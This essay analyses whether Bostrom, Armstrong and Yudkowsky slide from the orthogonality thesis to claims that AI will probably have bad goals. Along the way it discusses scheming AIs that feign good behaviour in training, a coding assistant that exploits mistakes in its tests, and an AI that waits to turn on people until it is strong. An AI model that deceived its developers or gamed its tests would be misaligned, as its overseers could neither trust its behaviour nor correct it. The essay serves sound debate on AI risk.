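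In a later exchange under the essay, a commenter suggested why schemers might win this count too. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "The goal is" followed by whatever random bits are in memory. The shorter one leaves more bits free and gives the system a random goal. He granted that deception takes extra computation, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this is some evidence against scheming. But he thought the extra computation might be negligible for a powerful AI, which would be capable of such planning anyway.

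His opponent in that exchange asked what counting the options added once people had weighted them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. Another participant replied that on any reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the weight still fell on goals that people wouldn't want. That may be true, but it is a claim about how training works, and the number of possible goals doesn't establish it.

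### Predicting goals from training

An experiment that came up in the same exchange gives some idea of what better evidence looks like. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. The problem went away when the coin was somewhere else in just a couple of percent of training episodes.

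This result gives some support to both pessimists and optimists. The agent learned the wrong goal even though its training looked sensible. But the goal it learned, "go right", was one that a person looking at the training levels might have guessed, rather than an arbitrary one out of the astronomical number that would have fitted the data, and a small change to the levels corrected it. The result doesn't apply straightforwardly to scheming, because a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was for as long as it thought it was in training, and this agent was far too simple to scheme.

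Belrose and Pope want to predict an AI's goals in much this way, from the behaviour in the training data. They think talk of an AI's goals just summarises patterns in its behaviour, and that it is a mistake to picture a separate "goal slot" that could hold anything. Their example is a hospital planning system that generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. One could call avoiding lawsuits its inner goal. But if it searched through vastly more plans, they would expect it to find odd ones, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital.

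They go further and say that a system which behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aligned in every sense that matters in practice, and that evolution faced a similar task. Commenters found this too optimistic. One pointed out that fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and about 1.0 in China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution reliably aligned people with reproduction. Conditions changed, and behaviour that used to produce children stopped doing so. Another commenter disputed their claim that deep learning is biased towards networks that generalise as humans want. In his view, people have learned to guess how networks will generalise, and they collect more data when the results are wrong.

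Belrose and Pope end by putting the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their attack on counting arguments doesn't justify so low a number, because refuting a reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They do give some separate reasons to doubt it. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. But they describe these reasons "very briefly" and leave the details for a future post.

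Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a "behavioral selection model", which predicts an AI's motivations from what training selects. Suppose a coding assistant earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. Selection would eliminate an assistant that cared only about paperclips and ignored the tests. An assistant that wanted to help its users would usually do well, but one that wanted to pass the tests would do slightly better, because it would also exploit any mistakes in them. A schemer that wanted paperclips and understood its situation might do just as well as the assistant that wanted to pass. Selection would then rule out most possible goals but leave at least two bad candidates, and judging which is more likely requires knowing which motivations training produces most easily. Developers can also change what gets selected by fixing the mistakes in the tests.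 An assistant that wanted to pass would then lose its advantage over one that wanted to help, though the schemer would pass the corrected tests too.

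## Did Bostrom and Armstrong slide from possible to likely?

Bostrom has written about orthogonality at length twice, in the 2012 paper that introduced the thesis and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the paper he mostly keeps to the possibility claim, but he also remarks in passing that simple goals would be easier to give an AI than human-like ones. In the book he uses that remark to argue that the first superintelligence may have a goal as bad as the paperclip maximizer's. Belrose accuses him of inferring the probable from the possible. Whether she is right depends largely on whether the remark counts as a separate argument.

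### The 2012 paper

Three phrases in the paper suggest more than possibility. In stating the thesis, Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are axes along which possible agents "can freely vary". Later he mentions "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". Before introducing the thesis, he also writes that it "would be easier" to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values.

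In context, Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" is about what is possible. It describes "possible agents", and his next sentence restates the claim with "could in principle". He also lists some constraints, which he calls weak. A simple mind is limited in what it can store, and an agent might need some processing power before it makes sense to say that it has a given set of motives. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

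"Independence" is a worse choice of word, since it suggests the independence claim. But Bostrom uses it while arguing that people may still be able to predict what such agents will do, and he suggests three ways. If the designers are competent, the agent will have the goal they intended, so it helps to know who will build it and what they will want. If the AI is a digital copy of a human brain, it might inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. And instrumental convergence makes some of an agent's behaviour predictable whatever its final goal.

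Someone could accept all this and still hold the independence claim, because knowing who made an AI might tell you a lot about its goals even if knowing how intelligent it is told you nothing. But these paragraphs make clear that Bostrom does not picture a superintelligence's goal as a random draw from all possible goals.

Bostrom limits the thesis further in a footnote, where he writes that it concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". He probably meant this mainly as a warning that people might build a superintelligence without managing to make it care about them. But the footnote covers arbitrary goals too, so by his own account the thesis doesn't imply anything about which goals are easy to instil. His remark that simple goals would be easier is therefore a separate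 claim about engineering that doesn't follow from the thesis.

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper says this remark asserts "a fairly strong relationship" between intelligence and motivation, though not a comforting one. That isn't quite right, because simple goals could be easier to build at every level of intelligence, in which case knowing a system's intelligence wouldn't help predict its goals. But the remark does imply that some goals are more likely than others, which the image of two freely varying axes doesn't show.

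Bostrom returns to the remark at the end of the paper. He writes that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity. With deliberate effort, they might be able to build one that does. But a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build. He draws no conclusion about what people will build.

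The paper therefore meets at most condition (a) of the working test, because Bostrom uses "independence" for a claim about possibility. He never relies on the likelihood claim. The objections he answers, such as the one about moral truth, are to the possibility claim, and he defends that claim without retreating from a bolder one.

### What changed in the book

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller), was an early critic of the paper's wording. In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), he objected that at least two of the constraints Bostrom called "weak" were strong. He argued, for instance, that a limit on memory rules out innumerable goals for any given agent. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), he discussed how Bostrom had revised the passage for *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had dropped the word "weak" but still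 wrote of the independence of intelligence and motivation, and Cannon thought the qualifications, strictly speaking, defeated that point. Cannon was willing to accept a milder version, that goals can vary much more than people would guess from the humans and animals they know.

He didn't compare the passages about which goals are easier to build, where Bostrom's wording changed more.

| | *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
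| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions to the thesis | "some weak constraints" | "Some qualifications could be added" |
| How Bostrom introduces the thesis | "the main idea" | "the basic point about the independence of intelligence and motivation" |
| Building an AI that values only digits of pi, compared with one that has humane values | "probably technically easier" | "in fact technically a lot easier" |
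| What follows for the first superintelligence | No conclusion | Absent a special effort, it "may have some such random or reductionistic final goal" |

Cannon's objection matters little for AI risk. He is right that countless goals are too long for any given mind to hold, but plenty of short ones would be dangerous, and a pocket calculator's inability to have complicated goals doesn't make them less so. His comparison is still useful because it is the closest known example of the challenge and response that condition (c) requires. Cannon only guessed that others might have given Bostrom similar feedback, and the change may have had nothing to do with Cannon. Either way, Bostrom didn't retreat to a more modest claim. He stopped calling the exceptions weak, but he moved "independence" into the sentence that introduces the thesis and became more confident about which goals are easy.

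### "Absent a special effort"

The conclusion in the last row of the table comes from chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?" Bostrom repeats his warning against blithe assumptions and says he will consider later whether deliberate effort could produce a superintelligence with good values. He adds that a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate pi is no less possible and a lot easier to build. He concludes that "this suggests" that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have a goal of that kind.

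Bostrom's "may" must mean that there is a serious chance of such a goal. If it meant only that such a goal is possible, the sentence would add nothing to the orthogonality thesis, and "absent a special effort" would have no purpose, because a bad goal would still be possible after a special effort. Bostrom is therefore making the milder half of the likelihood claim, on the condition that no special effort is made.

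He doesn't infer this from possibility alone. Written out in full, the argument is roughly:

1. A superintelligence that wants only digits of pi is possible.
2. It is much easier to build than one with humane values.
3. Unless developers make a special effort, they will tend to end up with something that is easier to build.
4. So, unless they make a special effort, there is a serious chance that the first superintelligence will have a goal of this kind.

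Bostrom leaves step 3 unstated, and it isn't obviously true. A calculator that always displays zero is easier to make than one that adds, but shops don't sell it because nobody wants it. How easy something is to build matters more when the builders don't mind what they get, or when they try to build the harder thing and fail without noticing.

Elsewhere in chapter 8 Bostrom does give reasons to think developers might fail to build an AI that does what they want. An AI might behave well while it is weak and turn on people only once it is strong enough to win. Or it might achieve the goal its developers gave it in a way they would hate. Told to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their facial muscles into smiles. How often these failures would happen is open to question, but they are reasons to worry even about developers' best efforts, and they go beyond the orthogonality thesis.

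Bostrom's argument also supports only half of the phrase "random or reductionistic". If simple goals are easier to build, that is some reason to expect a reductionistic goal, meaning a very simple one, but not a random one. Most possible goals are long and complicated, so a goal picked at random from all of them would probably not be simple. To expect a random goal, Bostrom would need something like the even draw over possible goals, and this passage gives no argument for one.

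The passage is one part of a larger argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, combines the orthogonality thesis with two other premises, instrumental convergence and the claim that a superintelligence would have the means to seize every resource on Earth. Together they are meant to show that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. The diagram states the orthogonality thesis as the claim that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals, which is closer to the independence claim than to Bostrom's own definition. Neither version implies that bad goals are likely, so in Bostrom's text that conclusion has to rest on the premise about ease.

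"Default" here means what happens if nobody makes a special effort. To make a forecast, Bostrom would also have to estimate how likely people are to make that effort and how likely it is to work. He postpones the question of whether it could work, so the passage alone gives only a conditional warning.

### Belrose's reading and the reply to it

Belrose thinks "the most straightforward reading" of chapters 7 and 8 is that Bostrom commits the fallacy of inferring that something is probable because it is possible. The commenter who had defended the thesis against her replied by quoting the passage about pi. He thought Bostrom was making two separate points. The first is that people can't assume things will necessarily be fine, which follows from orthogonality and which the commenter considered extremely obvious. The second is that it is technically easier to give an AI a simple goal, so such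 goals might be more likely.

The commenter himself rejected this second point. He hadn't looked up Bostrom's arguments for it and expected them to be weak and "easily defeated, at least ex-post". But he thought Bostrom was trying to avoid the fallacy, and that a bad premise is a different fault from a bad inference. He still held Bostrom partly responsible for likely misreadings, because Bostrom could have named the fallacy and disclaimed it. Earlier in the exchange, he had said he wouldn't be very surprised to find the motte-and-bailey somewhere, particularly in Bostrom.

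The text supports the commenter's reading. "Technically a lot easier" is a claim about difficulty, not possibility, and Belrose has to ignore it to find the fallacy she describes. If Bostrom had left those words out, she would be right, because he would have moved directly from "no less possible" to what the first superintelligence may want.

But it is easy to see how she arrived at her reading. The whole inference depends on a premise that Bostrom states in a few words between dashes, in a sentence mainly about possibility, and he gives no argument for it there. A reader in a hurry will see "no less possible", then "This suggests", and connect the two. Chapter 8 is also only part of the case, and the passage about pi gives the thinnest version of it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, divides the wider case for AI safety work into seven premises and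 places the first four across chapters 1 to 9.

The book meets condition (a) of the working test, since Bostrom introduces a claim about possibility as a point about independence. It partly meets (b), because he relies on a conditional form of the likelihood claim. There is no evidence for (c), since neither Belrose nor the commenter cites an occasion when someone challenged that claim and Bostrom fell back on mere possibility. The book doesn't meet (d), because he gives the bold claim some separate support, though it is weak. His argument is poor and badly signposted, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey.

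Bostrom's other writing from the time is cautious too. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) says that passing control of the future to machines is risky because "they may not share our values". Ten years later, in a retrospective on *Superintelligence*, Quillette (2024) described the whole idea of an AI takeover as based on the orthogonality thesis, which it took to be the view that a superintelligence's final goals "may not be aligned with human values". This description kept Bostrom's "may" but made it part of the thesis itself. A plain disclaimer in chapter 8, like the footnote in the 2012 paper, might have prevented some of this confusion.

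### Are simple goals easier to build?

When Bostrom wrote, it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal directly into a machine. A few lines of code can compute digits of pi, but nobody knows how to define human welfare in code. If an AI gets its goal this way, he is very plausibly right that computing pi would be the easier goal to give it.

Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the same Oxford institute, defended the same thesis but assumed nearly the opposite. He wrote that human goals are "the easiest goals for us to understand" and hence the easiest to try to give an AI. He also expected designers to make their AIs as similar to humans as they could, because human minds are their only real model of general intelligence. The two may have meant different kinds of ease, since a goal can be hard to write down from scratch but easy to copy from an example.

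Modern developers do something closer to copying. They train a large network to predict text that people have written, then adjust its behaviour with further examples and rewards. Belrose argues that which goals are easy to instil then depends heavily on the data. Human writing contains many examples of people explaining things, giving advice and apologising, and hardly any of an agent that cares only about pi. A company that wanted such an agent would have to put together unusual training data and work against much of what the network had already learned, so Bostrom's premise looks wrong as he stated it.

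That doesn't make the opposite premise safe to rely on. Even if it is easy to get a system to behave helpfully, it may not be easy to make helpfulness its final goal, and a system scheming toward some other goal would behave helpfully too. Human-like goals also aren't always benign. To show how widely human motives vary, Armstrong listed people ranging from religious saints and firefighters to serial killers, and he recalled the many people who used to enjoy public torture.

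Someone making Bostrom's argument now could also use a better premise, that it is often easier to reward what one can measure than what one wants. For example, a coding assistant can learn to pass the tests whether or not its code helps anyone. "Pass the tests" is a simpler goal than "help the user" in much the sense Bostrom had in mind, and developers could instil it unintentionally. Such a goal would be close to what the developers intended, so it would not be random or as strange as an obsession with pi. This premise does not settle whether the result would be catastrophic.

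### Armstrong and "extremely little constraint"

Armstrong is more explicit than Bostrom about the limits of the thesis. He says that it is false "taken literally", and excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He tries to show only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other goal can exist, not that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense".

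He doesn't claim to prove even that much for agents that people could actually build. He argues for what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". Cooper finds it much more natural to read this as saying that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motivations. Byrnes called that reading unfair and said that anyone who reads it that way doesn't know what "constraint" means.

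Byrnes is right about the sentence. A library card puts extremely little constraint on which book you could borrow, but the librarian can still predict that you will probably take a recent thriller rather than a drainage manual. Armstrong's sentence also ends with "could have". Cooper replied that it doesn't matter whether readers know what the word means if their misunderstanding affects what they decide. That may be so, but this is a complaint about a foreseeable misreading, and Armstrong's wording is about as clear as one could expect.

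Cooper would have a better case against the paper's opening. Armstrong lists famous scientists whose ethics ranged from very humanitarian (Darwin) through amoral (von Braun) to vindictive (Newton). He takes these examples to "hint" that high intelligence doesn't strongly affect ethics, and calls the two orthogonal in the sense of "varying independently of each other, to some extent". The list doesn't support this claim about real people. It shows that brilliant people can be nasty, but testing whether brilliance makes people nicer would require a comparison with people who aren't brilliant. This is a small slide from what is possible to what is typical, though Armstrong hedges the point twice and doesn't build on it.

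Armstrong's conclusion has a similar problem. He writes that there are "no shortcuts" to knowing an agent's goals, and that people can't rely on it being moral just because it is superintelligent. Cooper objects that people can't be perfectly certain of anything, yet they rely on the sunrise and on one another. Most readers would therefore take Armstrong to mean that the danger is large enough to worry about in practice, which he hasn't shown. He gives reasons to think intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it could still be useful evidence of them.

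### Armstrong's opponent

Armstrong argues at greatest length against a view he calls Convergence, that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals". He asks the reader to imagine someone who can build a superintelligence and wants it to share their goal. If Convergence is true, the attempt must fail for nearly every goal, even if the builder knows about the problem and uses every available trick to avoid it. Armstrong concludes that Convergence is very unlikely. He quotes a quip to the same effect, about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

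Armstrong admits that a weaker view, Incompleteness, would be enough to refute the orthogonality thesis. On this view, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. He says his argument works less well against Incompleteness because some goals might well be out of reach. But the view that matters most for the likelihood claim is weaker still. On this view, superintelligences could have nearly any goal but will mostly have decent ones. Armstrong lists claims that he says anyone who denies the thesis has to believe. Cooper argues that all of them could be false and superintelligences' motivations could still be strongly correlated, as human motivations are.

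Armstrong's argument is mildly encouraging about how AI will turn out. It assumes that builders can generally give a machine the goal they want. If they can do this with almost any goal, they should also be able to build a kind machine, which most developers presumably want. Armstrong does ask why accidents and faulty implementation might not scatter AIs' goals more widely instead of drawing them together. That would be much worse news, but he raises it only as a question for believers in Convergence and doesn't pursue it.

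"Very unlikely" is a claim about probability, and a commenter on the 2012 draft of the paper thought it was too strong. The commenter suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might lead every such AI to the same goal, since philosophers dislike arbitrariness. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was "very unlikely, not that it's impossible", and asked why philosophical ability should have this effect if mathematical ability wouldn't. If he had been playing motte-and-bailey, he could have said here that he had only ever been talking about possibility, but he defended the claim about probability.

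The draft also had a section, which he left out of the published paper, on what he called the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". He argued that as long as nobody knows how AI will be built, people should assume that they could build a superintelligence with more or less any goal. But he expected this version to have "pretty much collapsed" just before the first AIs, when the most likely outcome would be an AI with particular goals, either the ones its designers wanted or specific mistakes.

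Armstrong makes the same point more briefly in the published paper. He says that the first AIs will come from a specific team with specific goals in mind, whose methods will probably focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". For such a team, he writes, the relevance of the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence won't guarantee good goals and that the team will have to work carefully to instil them. This is almost exactly the disclaimer that Belrose's opponent wanted from Bostrom. Armstrong is a poor example of the motte-and-bailey because, although his loose talk of independence meets condition (a), he never claims that AI systems will probably have bad goals.

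## Did Yudkowsky slide from possible to likely?

Unlike Armstrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that AI systems will probably have bad goals, and he has long predicted that they will destroy humanity. He therefore meets condition (b) of the working test whenever he argues for that prediction. The remaining questions are how he supports it and how he responds to objections.

### At least one possible agent

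Yudkowsky and his co-editors write in their Arbital entry that the orthogonality thesis asserts "there exists at least one possible agent such that…" over the whole space of possible designs. The thesis doesn't concern whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximizer or a nice AI.

They also allow that some designs limit which goals an agent can have. Their example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily alter it to care about making huge diamonds. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that some other design could have that goal. Belrose's point about training data is also compatible with the thesis, since training on data is only one way to construct an agent.

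A hasty reader could mistake two details for forecasts. When the editors write that orthogonality is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice", they are discussing the tractability claim and mean that nobody should make it true by definition. The 99% confidence that Yudkowsky defends in the comments refers to whether a paperclip maximizer could exist and be nearly as efficient as any other agent, not to doom. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought 99% was too high even for that claim.

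### A million bits of mind

The entry's first argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is enormous. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds. The editors argue that a claim of the form "some mind has property P" therefore has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> chances to be true, while "no mind has property P" has as many chances to be false.

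Some invented numbers show how little this implies about likelihood. Suppose only one mind in 2<sup>1,000</sup> is brilliant and wants nothing but paperclips. Since 2<sup>1,000</sup> has 302 digits, nobody picking minds at random would ever find one. But the space contains

> 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> / 2<sup>1,000</sup> = 2<sup>999,000</sup>

of them. Paperclip maximizers certainly exist in this space, and the chance that any given mind is one is negligible. Making the space larger adds more of them without changing that chance. The argument also works equally well for brilliant minds that are devoted to human welfare.

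The editors admit that the argument is "exceptionally generic". They test it on the belief that 2 + 2 = 5, which some of the many possible minds presumably hold. But a sceptic could accept this and still expect such minds to be weak, hard to specify or "unlikely to occur in the actual real world". Someone who finds a desire for paperclips just as bizarre can say the same about paperclip maximizers. The editors concede that, for that person, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of the thesis. This is weaker even than the possibility claim, which requires the paperclip maximizer to be highly intelligent. The editors rely on other arguments to support anything stronger, and none of those concerns what companies will build.

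The imagery is less careful. A companion entry depicts all humans as one tiny dot inside a vast sphere of possible minds, to stop readers from thinking of an AI as a foreigner with odd customs. But readers can easily go on to imagine developers throwing a dart at the sphere, and so assume without argument that all possible goals are equally likely.

Anton Geraschenko raised a related complaint on Arbital in January 2016. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, he objected that people defended a version of the thesis that was true but useless, and used one that was useful but implausible. He wanted to "narrow down mind space" to the part that matters for getting a good outcome. The Arbital entry does include a narrower claim among its refinements, that the methods humans could use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both aligned and unaligned systems. This is more relevant to policy because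 it leaves out designs that nobody could find, but it still doesn't establish how likely either outcome is.

### The list for Bryan Caplan

The best evidence for the charge dates from March 2016. The economist Bryan Caplan had asked people who worry about one particular catastrophe why it worried them more than others. Yudkowsky (2016) replied on Caplan's blog with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) responded to each one.

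| | Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Orthogonality | Intelligence can serve any compact goal, and AIs are "not automatically nice". | Agrees that AIs aren't automatically nice; finds the rest too full of jargon to judge |
| 2. Instrumental convergence | A paperclip maximizer would seek resources, use people's atoms and hide its intentions until it was nearly sure of winning. | Agrees |
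| 3. Rapid capability gain | AIs might improve very quickly, or come to differ hugely in capability. | Disagrees, "at least in spirit" |
| 4. Conclusion | The first three together imply that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to be solved. | Disagrees |

Yudkowsky's fourth statement also includes the claim that advanced AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". It is hard to see where this comes from. Statement 1 says only that niceness isn't automatic, and statement 2 describes what a paperclip maximizer would do if someone built one. The missing step is easier to see if we split the probability in two:

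> P(dangerous goal) = P(developers miss the goal they want) × P(the result is dangerous, if they miss)

Leaving aside developers who want something dangerous, the chance that an AI is dangerous is the chance that its developers fail to give it the goal they intended, multiplied by the chance that such a failure makes it dangerous. Instrumental convergence is a reason to think the second number is high, because an AI with almost any goal that leaves people out would have a use for their resources. Orthogonality removes one reason to think the first number must be tiny, which is that a clever enough machine would correct the mistake by itself. But neither thesis establishes how often developers will fail. If the second number is 90%, the overall chance is 0.9% when developers fail one time in a hundred and 72% when they fail eight times in ten.

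A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quoted Yudkowsky's four statements and objected that they show only that AI won't necessarily be aligned. The commenter called them "completely compatible" with alignment being easy, and with people obviously attempting it because they don't want to die. Someone replied that the quotation stopped just before Yudkowsky writes that "there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve". The commenter answered, "ah i see i hadn't seen that".

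The rest of that sentence helps Yudkowsky even more than the reply did. He contrasts a difficult problem with "the sort of thing you can handle straightforwardly with a moderate effort". So after his four statements, he still treats it as undecided whether alignment is easy, which is what the objector said the statements left undecided. Read this way, statement 4 means that somebody has to do the work. Bridges aren't automatically strong either, and making them strong is a critical problem even though engineers nearly always solve it.

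His four further reasons, which he letters A to D, are meant to show that moderate effort won't be enough:

- A. Rockets explode under stresses that a bridge never faces, so the care that suffices for bridges doesn't suffice for rockets. He expects superhuman intelligence to break ordinary machine learning practice in the same way.
- B. A probe to Neptune has to work the first time. Tests on Earth don't reproduce the journey, and engineers can't send a software fix if the antenna has failed.
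- C. As in cryptography, something intelligent may be searching for flaws. Developers may choose a criterion that seems to capture what they want, while the highest-scoring outcome is something they never thought of. If they block that outcome, the search may settle on a similar one.
- D. Getting today's systems to work doesn't force anyone to solve these problems, and he thought the people trying to build general AI took less care than engineers take over an ordinary bridge.

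None of this follows from orthogonality. C is a reason to expect developers to miss the goal they want, and D is a reply to the point that they will obviously try to hit it. These reasons may be weak. They are mostly analogies, and the rocket analogy holds only if more intelligence strains safety measures as acceleration strains a fuel tank, which a sceptic would dispute. But they support the bold claim separately from orthogonality, which is what condition (d) is about.

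Yudkowsky deserves some blame for the layout. The numbered list looks complete because it has premises and a conclusion that they "in combination imply", and it is short enough to copy into a comment. The reasons that bear on likelihood come after the conclusion, so it isn't surprising that someone who knew the list had never seen them.

### What does "by default" mean?

The letter to Caplan ends with a much stronger claim than the list. Yudkowsky writes that, given the causes he sees at work, "the default outcome is the destruction of everything in our future light cone". Our future light cone is everywhere anything from Earth could ever reach.

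Much of the quarrel over the list was about the word "default". Max_He-Ho, a commenter and doctoral student in the philosophy of AI, took "not aligned by default" to mean that a random AI is probably not aligned. He wanted to start from a random point in the space of possible goals, estimate a baseline probability of alignment, and then update on everything known about developers and training. He expected the baseline to be extremely low. He also agreed that orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't tell us whether alignment is hard. As evidence that it is hard, he pointed to the years in which clever people had failed to find a general solution.

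In the letter itself, Yudkowsky describes what happens "if we stay on the present track and nothing else changes". He assumes developers will act as they do now, including whatever care they already take, so he isn't imagining a random draw.

But this gloss comes late, after A to D. In statement 4, a reader has only orthogonality and instrumental convergence to explain why AI would do harm "by default", so the random reading is the natural one. If we read the statement as charitably as we read the bridge example, "by default" means "unless someone does the work". By the end of the letter it means "unless people do something different from what they are doing now", which is a far stronger claim. A new bridge would fall down if no one did the engineering work, but hardly any would if engineers carried on as they do now. The letter comes closest here to the slide that critics describe, and it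 would be one without A to D to connect the two claims.

The current course of AI development could also turn out to be safe, and for this reason one commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* called "by default" a murky term. Developers might not build AI as an unbounded optimiser, a possibility the commenter credited to the researcher Eric Drexler, and one might call that outcome the default too. Another commenter replied that powerful systems were very likely to develop dangerous goals of their own even if nobody wrote them in. The two disagreed about how AI development works, and both could accept the orthogonality thesis.

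Yudkowsky also says that if advanced AI arrives and doesn't destroy everything, something surprising must have happened. People may have sharply changed how they talk and act about the problem, or he may have been wrong to reject moral internalism (roughly, the view that anyone who understands what is right will be moved to do it). The alignment problem may have been far easier than it looked, methods for making weaker systems safe may have worked surprisingly well on superhuman ones, or there may have been some other surprise. Of the explanations he names, only moral internalism concerns orthogonality. If he had inferred doom from the orthogonality thesis alone, he would have had no reason to list the others. He adds that such a surprise "wouldn't be extremely surprising", which is hard to reconcile with the tone of the rest.

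### "Only probabilities matter"

Caplan made the objection about possibility and likelihood six years before Cooper's post, though he didn't discuss A to D. He called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature, including humans, is automatically nice. He wrote that the conclusion would follow only if Yudkowsky replaced statement 1 with something like 1′, that AIs "have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found 1′ plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and such AIs scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. He also complained that every scenario has a "possibility" of rapid capability gain, and wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

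This is the kind of challenge that condition (c) requires, and Yudkowsky answered it in the comments. If he had been playing motte-and-bailey, he could have replied that he had only ever said AIs aren't automatically nice, which Caplan accepted. Instead he wrote, "I agree that 'possibility' doesn't mean anything and only probabilities matter." The remark was about rapid capability gain, but he went on to treat 1′ in the same way. He asked Caplan to choose between three reasons for not worrying:

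- a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than people;
- one of roughly human intelligence wouldn't be dangerous, and Caplan didn't expect them to become much smarter;
- AIs as un-nice as that were improbable unless governments made them deliberately.

The last of these more or less denies the likelihood claim. When shown the gap between his premises and his conclusion, Yudkowsky didn't retreat and asked whether that was where they disagreed.

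He didn't argue for his side of it either. His comment doesn't mention reasons A to D, which he had already given, so anyone who read only Caplan's reply and the comment wouldn't know why he thought accidents were likely. Another reader made a plainer case below, pointing out that every large program ever written has had bugs, including ones the reader had repaired that corrupted whole hard drives. The reader had always begun those repairs by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, and said the universe has no reset switch or backups. This argument also has a gap, since most bugs make a program fail rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. But it is about likelihood and doesn't need the orthogonality thesis.

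The answer also depends on how probable something must be to count as "likely". One sceptical reader gave even odds to each of the four statements, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that people "probably" had nothing to worry about. But a 6% chance of a world-destroying superintelligence would easily count as the "non-trivial chance" in 1′. The same reader objected that most programs picked at random from mind-space don't work at all, and that nobody designs AI at random anyway. These are good objections to the dart and the sphere, but they don't address A to D.

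Caplan never took up the three options, according to a commenter in the later discussion of Cooper's post, but he and Yudkowsky did make a bet. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

The bet publicly commits Yudkowsky to the bold claim, but it is weaker evidence of his probabilities than it seems. If we ignore interest, he breaks even when the chance of doom by 2030 is 50%. But repaying double after 13 years is equivalent to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone happy to borrow at that rate could accept the bet while thinking doom by 2030 quite unlikely. In his comment the year before, Yudkowsky had said that nobody has good knowledge of when advanced AI will arrive, and that he seemed to be planning for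 a horizon of 8 to 40 years. With that range, the bet could easily come due before superintelligence exists.

### *AGI Ruin* and the 2025 book

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. He deals with orthogonality before the list, in a preliminary remark numbered −3. He assumes readers already know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true, and he sends everyone else to "a different introduction". He adds that none of the major effective altruist funders seems to be "visibly in denial" about either. He then explains what he means by calling alignment "lethally difficult". If he thought the two theses were enough to show that, he would have considered the funders already persuaded and had no reason to write the list.

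Yudkowsky and Soares put the likelihood claim in its most extreme form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, summarises their claim as saying that success for the AI companies would mean the end of life on Earth. In a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the orthogonality thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

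Aaronson is right in the sense that the case would fail without the orthogonality thesis. If great intelligence reliably brought kindness, building a superintelligence would be safe however carelessly people did it. But the thesis can't be what makes disaster likely. It is about all possible designs and is equally true whichever method people use, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to AI built with anything like current methods. Their prediction therefore needs a further premise about what today's training produces. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* disputes that premise. If its criticism is right, the book's mistake is about training and doesn't come from the orthogonality thesis.

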